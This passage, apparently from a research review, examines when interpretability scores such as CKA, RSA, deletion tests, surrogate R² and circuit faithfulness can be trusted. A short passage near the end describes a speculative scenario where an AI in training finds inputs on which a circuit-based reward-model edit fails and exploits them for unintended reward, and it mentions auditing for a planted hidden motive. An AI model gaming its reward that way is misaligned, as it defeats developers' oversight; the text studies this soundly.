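For Grad-CAM explanations, ROAR ranked the explanations in almost exactly the wrong order. F-Fidelity did much better but still made mistakes. These errors occurred only when the tests deleted important features; all these tests ranked the explanations perfectly when they kept the important features and deleted the others. On two text datasets, even plain deletion ranked the explanations almost perfectly. Zheng and colleagues recommend simpler tests for models that tolerate missing features well.

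Singh and colleagues object that fine-tuning changes the model one wanted to explain. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by counting an attribution as faithful only if it both predicts the effects of changes to the input and comes from a model whose original training covered inputs with such changes. A new model can be trained on such inputs, but this doesn't help with a model that already exists.

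### Deletion tests and saturated scores

A deletion test can also fail when the model's score is saturated, as loss recovered can inside language models. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (Biswas, 2026) reports this problem with detectors that estimate the probability that an image is fake. A first analysis with deletion curves produced the opposite ranking to every other measure. Good detectors give fakes a probability close to 1, which leaves their deletion curves little room to show differences.

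Suppose deleting the right part of a face lowers the log-odds of "fake" by 3. If a confident detector starts at log-odds of 8, the probability falls from 0.9997 to 0.993. If an unsure detector starts at 1, it falls from 0.73 to 0.12. The evidence lost is the same, but the second drop in probability is almost a hundred times larger. A deletion curve based on probabilities can therefore make the unsure detector's explanation look far more faithful.

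Biswas instead divided each image into an 8 × 8 grid and removed one patch at a time. The new score is the rank correlation between the importance that Grad-CAM gave the 64 patches and how much removing each patch changed the probability. It uses only the order of the changes, so it doesn't matter if all of them are tiny. The result was the reverse of the first one. Across 20 programs for making deepfakes, explanations were more faithful where the detector was better at spotting the fakes, with a correlation of 0.94. However, removing patches one at a time misses interchangeable evidence. If a detector can recognise a fake from either eye, removing one eye may change nothing.

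Deletion and insertion scores can also fail to penalise an explanation for including too much. Singh and colleagues compared two masks covering 25% and 89% of the same image. The deletion score was 0.118 for both, and the insertion scores were 0.981 and 0.986. They propose a score that subtracts the share of the image a mask covers, which gives 0.617 for the small mask and −0.019 for the large one. How much to penalise size is again a choice, since it doesn't follow from the meaning of "faithful".

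### Surrogates that copy a network but not its accuracy

Researchers sometimes explain a network by training a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate its outputs, instead of listing important features. The usual fidelity score is R², the share of the variance in the network's outputs that the surrogate explains. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows that a surrogate can score well and still miss what makes the network accurate.

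In one experiment, Eshbaugh used data on people's medical insurance costs. A linear surrogate matched the network's predictions with an R² of 0.92. But its R² against the actual costs was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on the data.

This is possible because the two models' errors can add up. The network leaves 13% of the variance in costs unexplained, and the surrogate leaves 8% of the variance in the network's predictions unexplained. If the predictions vary about as much as the costs do, the typical errors are √0.13 and √0.08 of the costs' standard deviation, or 0.36 and 0.28. In the worst case they add up to 0.64, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.59. A surrogate with a fidelity of 0.92 could therefore be much less accurate than the plain linear model.

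Eshbaugh attributes the lost accuracy to nonlinear patterns that the surrogate can't represent. That explains why the surrogate did worse than the network, but not why it did worse than the plain linear model, which can't represent those patterns either. If the network had predicted the correct average cost for every combination of features, its best linear imitation would have been the plain linear model, given enough data. The rest of the shortfall must come from errors the surrogate copied from the network, or from how Eshbaugh fitted and tested the models.

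A second experiment, on California house prices, shows that fidelity can stay the same while the comparison with the network reverses. Eshbaugh trained the models only on the middle 80% of homes by income, then tested them on all income groups.

| Income group | Fidelity (R²) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
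| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

In the highest group, the network was much less accurate than in the middle one, and the surrogate now predicted prices better than the network it was supposed to explain. The fidelity score is still valid, because an explanation of a network should reproduce its mistakes too. But testing whether a surrogate captures what makes a network accurate also requires comparing the surrogate's predictions with the true values and with the predictions of an equally simple model trained directly on the data.

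## Which properties a trustworthy score needs

The R² of 0.92 between the insurance network and its surrogate was calculated correctly and misled only people who read it as a measure of accuracy. Most of the other misleading scores were also calculated correctly but lacked a property that the conclusion depended on. The table lists one example from each of the eight cases.

| What researchers scored | Conclusion the score seemed to support | Missing property |
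|---|---|---|
| Layers of wide and deep image networks, with linear CKA | Many consecutive layers do much the same thing | Stability when a few inputs are left out |
| A BERT layer before and after deleting components, with linear CKA | The layer has lost nothing important | Sensitivity to functional change |
| Language and image models of different sizes, with CKA | Their overall geometry converges as they improve | A known chance baseline |
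| Speech models and spectral features on a few vowels, with RSA | One of them represents vowels better | Stability under the choice of inputs |
| A sparse autoencoder for GPT-4, with loss recovered | The explanation preserves nearly all of the model's ability | Resolution near the top |
| Sparse autoencoders on artificial data, with explained variance | They found the true features | Lower scores for wrong explanations; coverage of rare cases |
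| English descriptions of activations, with explained variance | The descriptions are true | Lower scores for wrong explanations; resistance to being optimised |
| Lists of important input features, with sufficiency or comprehensiveness | One list is more faithful than another | A stated claim |

### Claims, invariances and behaviour

Using a similarity score requires deciding which differences between representations don't matter. Let G be the set of changes that don't matter, such as all rotations. The score is consistent with that decision if it reaches its best value exactly when some change in G turns one representation into the other. It is inconsistent if a change in G worsens it, because that difference is irrelevant, or if a change outside G leaves it at its best value, because that difference is relevant.

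Procrustes distance suits the claim that two representations are the same up to rotation, CCA the claim that they are the same up to any invertible linear map, and linear CKA the claim that they are the same up to rotation, uniform scaling and shifts. The mutual nearest-neighbour score supports only the claim that both networks give each input the same neighbours. The claim that RSA supports depends on which distance the analyst chooses.

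Two scores with the same invariances can give different values for the same pair of layers, even if a perfect score means the same thing in both. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) compares linear CKA with normalised Bures similarity (NBS), which is the cosine between two centred tables after the best rotation. These scores have the same invariances but can differ by a factor of two or three. Suppose two layers have uncorrelated units of equal variance, and each unit in one layer has a correlation of 0.4 with its counterpart in the other. NBS is then 0.4, while CKA squares the correlations and gives 0.16, so calling the layers "40% similar" is meaningless without naming the score.

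A fidelity score evaluates what an explanation predicts about the model under specified changes. As Shanklin and colleagues argued, a list of important features alone does not specify such a prediction.

A score's sensitivity to functional change depends on the behaviour chosen, and the rank correlation that Ding and colleagues used can measure it. Scores computed from outputs, such as KL divergence, are sensitive by construction for the inputs tested. Among scores computed from activations, Procrustes distance narrowly did best in Ding and colleagues' tests, but Sweeney proved that no score of this type works for every purpose. Ding and colleagues expect even a good score's correlation with any single behaviour to be well below 1, because the score must reflect other differences too. They therefore look for scores that do consistently well across many behaviours.

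### Chance, ceiling and units

A score has a known chance baseline if we know what value to expect, in the particular comparison, when the representations are unrelated. A formula gives this value for the mutual nearest-neighbour score and debiased CKA, and shuffling the inputs gives it for any other score.

The threshold from shuffling allows a false positive in at most 5% of unrelated comparisons. Across 204 unrelated model pairs, that could still produce about ten apparent matches, so Gröger and colleagues also corrected for the number of comparisons. They caution that representational similarity has no true scale to check scores against. A calibrated score can show that two models are more alike than expected by chance, but a score of 0.2 doesn't mean their representations are 20% the same.

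A trustworthy score also needs a known ceiling. The ceiling is 1 when researchers record every unit of two networks, but lower for brain data with noise or missing neurons. For explanations, it is usually the original model's score.

A score has enough resolution if every difference that matters in practice changes it by more than random noise does. Checking this requires an estimate of the noise and a way to convert the score into a practical consequence. Chanin estimated the noise in autoencoder benchmarks from repeated runs. For language models, compute equivalents provide the conversion, and the raw increase in loss is a simpler alternative. Loss recovered lacks the advantages of either measure when its zero point is the loss of a destroyed model.

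Khaous and Wisniewski gave RSA a scale that runs from untrained networks to an exact match. The pre-trained models lead by 9.4% on this scale, but that doesn't show how much better they would be at recognising speech.

### Stability under other reasonable choices

Every comparison involves choices that the research question doesn't settle. Khaous and Wisniewski cite a brain-imaging project in which seventy teams tested the same nine hypotheses on the same data. Each team chose a different workflow, and the teams reported different results.

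Some of these choices are harmless. Khaous and Wisniewski separate a choice's common effect, the average change in all the systems' scores, from its differential effect, how much that change varies between systems. A different set of vowels might raise two models' scores by 0.10 each, which leaves the gap between them the same, or raise one by 0.10 and the other by 0.02, which changes the gap by 0.08. Stability therefore means that the gap between the systems changes little under the other choices a reasonable analyst might make, and especially that the same system still scores higher.

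The triplet similarity index has a guarantee of this kind when only a few inputs move. In a weaker test, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) computed linear CKA on 500 random subsets of 10,000 images each and found stable values for all pairs of models. Scores with a narrow RBF kernel, which depend on close neighbours, varied slightly more, even with 30,000 images per subset.

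CKA can give similar scores on different random subsets of a dataset even though it is sensitive to dominant images. If 1% of the dataset's images have extreme activations, nearly every random subset of 10,000 will contain about a hundred of them, so the scores will be similar and share the same distortion. To find the problem, researchers have to leave those images out or use a different dataset. Circuit scores fail even simple stability tests. Miller and colleagues found that seemingly minor changes in the ablation procedure altered them substantially.

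### Deliberately wrong explanations

The most direct way to check a fidelity score is to test it on deliberately wrong explanations. The score passes if it rates them below the correct explanation by more than its noise. Explained variance failed this check for English descriptions of activations, where the false start lowered the score by only 0.02. F-Fidelity passed a version of the check for some explanations of image classifiers, ranking them correctly as researchers added noise.

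Geng and colleagues applied a similar check to circuits in ten small models that other researchers had built to contain a known mechanism. They compared the circuit for this mechanism with altered circuits of the same size. On one task, in 71.7% of pairs, the circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well got the higher faithfulness score under zero ablation. These higher-scoring circuits agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the circuits they were paired with. When the ablation used activations from other prompts instead of zeros, the rate on the same task was 1.1%.

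A trustworthy score must also rank incorrect explanations reliably, because researchers who study a real model usually have only imperfect candidates to choose from. On another of the ten tasks, faithfulness never misranked a pair that included the known circuit. But among the altered circuits, it preferred the worse one in 4.5% of pairs when activations were replaced with those from other prompts, and in 18.2% when they were replaced with zeros.

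The wrong explanations used as controls should also be hard to beat. Korznikov and colleagues propose their partly frozen autoencoders as such a control. They argue that if a new design clearly outperformed them, that would be stronger evidence that it had learned real features.

Human judgement can't replace these checks. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri et al., 2026), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, discusses heatmaps for a network that recognises a bird. If the heatmap highlights the background, a viewer can't know whether the network relies on the background or the explanation is wrong. A heatmap that highlights the bird can also mislead, because a faulty explanation method may have produced a sensible heatmap for a flawed network.

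### The metric axioms

Some researchers use similarity scores to cluster hundreds of networks or to find the network closest to a given one. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, point out that the theory behind such methods assumes a proper distance, which mathematicians call a metric. A metric d has to meet three conditions:

- **Equivalence:** d(X, Y) = 0 exactly when X and Y count as the same.
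- **Symmetry:** d(X, Y) = d(Y, X).
- **Triangle inequality:** d(X, Z) ≤ d(X, Y) + d(Y, Z).

Equivalence restates the requirement of matching invariances. Linear regression is not symmetric, because predicting X from Y can be easier than predicting Y from X. The triangle inequality ensures that two networks close to a third are also fairly close to each other, as we expect of members of the same cluster.

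A common way to turn CKA into a distance, 1 − CKA, breaks the triangle inequality. Suppose representation A has one feature, C has one feature uncorrelated with it, and B has both, all with equal variance. CKA is 1/√2, or about 0.71, between A and B and between B and C, but 0 between A and C. The distances from A to B and from B to C therefore add up to about 0.59, which is less than the direct distance of 1 from A to C.

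Williams and colleagues fix this by taking the arccosine of CKA. If each input-by-input table is treated as one long vector, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and angles between vectors obey the triangle inequality. In the example, the angles are 45°, 45° and 90°, so the two smaller distances add up to exactly the largest.

Williams and colleagues prove that a score that fits a map from one representation to another is a metric if the allowed maps preserve distances and form a group, which means that the inverse of each map and the combination of any two are also allowed. Rotations meet both conditions. The best rotation from X to Y followed by the best one from Y to Z is itself a rotation from X to Z, so the distance from X to Z can't exceed the sum of the distances from X to Y and from Y to Z. CCA allows general linear maps, which don't preserve distances. To obtain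 a metric from it, Williams and colleagues first rescale each table so that all directions have equal variance, and then allow only rotations.

One minus the mutual nearest-neighbour score obeys the triangle inequality without any such repair. For a single input, it equals the number of neighbours that appear on only one of the two lists, divided by 2k. Counts of this kind obey the inequality, and so does their average over all inputs.

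Violations also occur in real data. Williams and colleagues compared recordings from 48 regions of the mouse brain, which form 1,128 pairs. They found that 17 pairs were involved in at least one violation when the distance was one minus the cosine after the best rotation, and 14 pairs were when they used RSA. Among 100,000 random pairs of image networks, compared at their first layer, about 10% were involved in at least one violation. Switching to the arccosine version changed how a standard method clustered the brain regions, though the old and new clusterings were still 85% similar.

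The arccosine doesn't solve the other problems with CKA. It ranks pairs of networks by similarity in the same order as CKA, so outliers and directions of high variance still dominate. Two unrelated Gaussian tables with as many units as inputs have a CKA of about 0.5, which the arccosine converts to 60° rather than the desired 90°. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a representation's geometry may be only loosely tied to the algorithm the network implements. A researcher who only wants to know which of two networks is closer to a third doesn't need the triangle inequality.

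### Average fidelity and rare failures

Suppose an explanation reproduces a model perfectly on 9,999 inputs and fails completely on one, giving it an average fidelity of 0.9999. If the model handles ten million similar requests a day, the explanation fails on a thousand of them, and those may be the ones a safety team cares about most.

A high average fidelity limits how common failures can be. If fidelity ranges from 0 to 1 and averages 0.9999, at most 0.02% of inputs can have a fidelity of 0.5 or less. But we can't tell from the average which inputs these are, and someone who wants the model to misbehave can look for them.

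Random testing can easily miss failures that occur on one in 10,000 inputs. The chance that n random inputs include no such failure is 0.9999ⁿ, which is 90% for 1,000 inputs and 37% for 10,000. It takes about 30,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, proposed reporting high percentiles and the worst case found as well as the average, and worked out how many samples the percentiles require. In the simplest case, the largest of n independent values is at least as high as the true p-th percentile with probability 1 − pⁿ, with p as a fraction. The largest of 59 values is thus an upper bound on the 95th percentile with 95% confidence, though it may be far too high. A bound within about one percentile point takes 1,282 samples. For the 99.9th percentile, a bound with 99.9% confidence and a margin of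 0.05 points takes 31,236. No number of samples gives an upper bound on the worst case itself.

The test of three published circuits combined 1,000 prompts with replacement activations from 1,000 others, giving a million pairs per circuit. The table shows the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's.

| Circuit's task | Average | 99th percentile | Highest found |
|---|---|---|---|
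| Complete a range of years | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Name the next parameter in a code description | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Choose the right name | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

With natural logarithms, a divergence of 14.64 could arise if the model were certain of a word that the circuit gave a probability of about one in two million. These values come from a harsher test than usual, because uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso mixed prompts freely, whereas earlier work had matched each prompt with a similar one. This helps explain why even the averages are high.

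The worst cases were more informative than the averages. For the name task, many involved romantic objects such as a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in those contexts. The dataset had only eight objects, so others might cause worse failures. For the code task, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same replacement prompt, and the circuit tended to predict a parameter from that prompt. For the year task, by contrast, the circuit's most likely answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases. Its output diverged most from the model's when a late starting year such as 94 left few valid answers.

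An average can also hide how poorly a circuit matches its model on the inputs the model gets wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) finds that existing circuits often reproduce their models' wrong answers less well than their right ones. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and a circuit reproduces 98% of its right answers but only 40% of its wrong ones. The circuit still matches the model on 95% of inputs, although it misses most of the errors someone might want explained. The paper also traces some of the missing computations, which recover part of the errors.

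A score accounts for rare, high-stakes inputs if it reports them separately or weights each failure by the harm it causes. Suppose an explanation's failure causes 1 unit of harm on an ordinary input and 10,000 on a dangerous one. Failing on 1% of ordinary inputs then adds 0.01 to the average harm, while failing on a dangerous input that occurs once in 10,000 adds 1. None of the standard similarity or fidelity scores reports such inputs separately or weights failures by harm by default. Percentiles and worst cases help somewhat, but only for the kinds of input that researchers have sampled.

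### Scores as optimisation targets

Besides making comparisons, researchers use scores to select explanations and train networks, which means optimising the score. A score is robust to optimisation if raising it also raises the quality it stands for, even among the highest-scoring candidates. A correlation between score and quality across existing networks or explanations doesn't establish this.

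Suppose a score is the sum of an explanation's true quality and an unrelated error, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a correlation of 0.71 with quality. The highest-scoring of 1,000 explanations will score about 4.6 points above average, but only 2.3 of those points will come from quality. The explanation with the highest quality will be about 3.2 points above average in quality. If large errors are much more common than a bell curve predicts, almost all of the highest score can be error.

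Training to improve a score can do more damage than selecting by it, because training can produce candidates nobody would have proposed. Davari and colleagues trained networks whose CKA maps resembled a carrot or a goblin, with almost no loss of accuracy. Reinforcement learning made it possible to reconstruct activations more accurately from their English descriptions, while the claims in those descriptions became less plausible.

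For circuits, Geng and colleagues call the problem an objective-level recovery gap. Search methods look for the circuit with the highest faithfulness at a given size. If circuits that happen to work well with the replacement activations score higher, a better search method will find more of them, so improving the search can't correct the error. Even with a more usual ablation, which takes activations from other prompts, the worse of two altered circuits sometimes scored higher on faithfulness in all 14 tasks they studied, at rates from 0.7% to 16.3%.

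No score in the eight cases has a general guarantee that it will still track its target quality when optimised. Researchers can test for this problem by deliberately optimising the score and measuring the target quality separately, as Davari and colleagues did with accuracy. They can also search for explanations with one score and evaluate them with another, but the second score loses its independence if they keep choosing whichever explanation does best on it.

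In a scenario that Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso describe as speculative, developers use a circuit to edit a reward model. The AI system in training may then find the situations in which the edit fails, because there it can earn reward the developers didn't intend. A failure that is rare in random tests may therefore not stay rare under optimisation.

### Conflicts between the properties

No score can fully have all these properties, because some conflict. A score that is invariant to a change can't detect that change. For example, a score that is invariant to rotation can't detect that a feature has moved from one unit to another, which matters to anyone who wants to edit that unit.

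A score with broad invariances, which treats many differences between representations as irrelevant, can also be less stable on a small set of inputs. Williams and colleagues found that scores with more freedom to align two representations need more inputs before they settle. For the convolutional layers of image networks, one such score was still rising at 10,000 test images.

Worst-case coverage depends on inputs that nobody has sampled, so researchers have to search for inputs that cause failures or let an adversary choose the inputs. Worst-case tests can be too strict, as Bushnaq and colleagues found when they split a language model's weights into simple pieces. They identify the pieces that matter for a given input, so removing the others should not change the output. If this holds for too few combinations of removed pieces, explanations of separate parts of the model don't fit together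 coherently. But if it has to hold for every combination, the test can reject explanations that most people would consider valid.

Suppose 10,000 unused pieces each shift an output by 0.001, half of them upwards and half downwards. Removing a random half typically changes the output by about 0.05, because the shifts mostly cancel. An adversary who removes the 5,000 pieces that push upwards changes it by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues don't fully answer how much robustness to require. They suggest starting from the combinations that someone would realistically want to remove when studying or editing the model. They add that failures on a few inputs may do little harm if an edited model behaves as expected on nearly all the others. Tolerating such failures is reasonable for many edits, but not for an audit for rare, dangerous behaviour.

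*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* makes a similar trade-off. Suppose the explanation of a unit is that its value is above some threshold exactly when a word in a program is a variable containing text. To pass causal scrubbing, replacing that value with any other normal value above the threshold should not affect performance. In early tests, even part of this standard was much harder to meet than the one set by mean ablation. The paper therefore uses mean ablation, but acknowledges that safety guarantees need a way to check that an explanation is faithful.

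Even a stricter reconstruction score can't distinguish between two explanations that reconstruct the activations equally well. Choosing between them requires other evidence, such as ablations or tests on artificial data, and these methods have their own weaknesses.

### A general list or requirements for each use

Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 publications on automatic tests of explanations, rather than similarity scores, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups under seven headings: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. They argue that the field lacks agreed standards and that a shared framework would make methods easier to compare. A fixed list also makes it harder to leave out a test that a favoured method would fail.

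Reviewers disagree about which properties to include. Of the earlier reviews that Dembinsky and colleagues compare, one uses only faithfulness, another adds robustness and complexity, and two use a list of twelve properties. Properties on the same list can also conflict. Dembinsky and colleagues note that a technically correct explanation isn't necessarily plausible to people, or vice versa.

Shanklin and colleagues argue from measurement theory that requirements should depend on the use. They adapt a scheme from political science that separates a general concept, its precise specification for a particular purpose, and the indicators that measure the specified quantity. Better measurement can resolve a disagreement between two indicators of the same quantity, but more data won't resolve one between two specifications, because they define different quantities. The scheme also fits similarity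 scores, since ordinary and debiased CKA are two indicators of the same quantity, while CKA and the mutual nearest-neighbour score specify "similar" differently.

An explanation's use can help settle a specification, because it affects what has to be explained, which rules apply and what purposes the explanation serves. Credit refusal notices, for example, are meant to discourage discrimination as well as help applicants, so they must give the real reasons even when a harmless-sounding one is available. A score designed for one of these purposes could rank two notices differently from a score designed for the other. Shanklin and colleagues limit their argument to explanations of individual decisions, but Bushnaq and colleagues' suggestion about realistic removals applies the same principle to explanations of a model's internals.

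Auditing experiments measure success at the task itself. Anthropic's experiment with a hidden motive measured whether AI agents found the motive, so it didn't need a fidelity score. It's clear why the result of such a test matters, but the test covers little, because finding one planted motive doesn't show that the method would find a different one that arose on its own.

The main danger of basing a score's requirements on its use is that researchers or companies can choose the use, and therefore the test, after seeing the results. Shanklin and colleagues recommend publishing each specification with its justification. Publishing them before anyone computes a score protects best against this.

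The two positions partly concern different properties. Every score needs a known chance baseline, an estimate of its noise and lower values for deliberately wrong explanations, because without them nobody can interpret the number for any purpose. The right invariances, test inputs and tolerance for rare failures depend on what the score is used for. Someone who wants to reuse a probe on a second network can usually accept a failure on one input in 10,000, but an auditor looking for rare deception can't.
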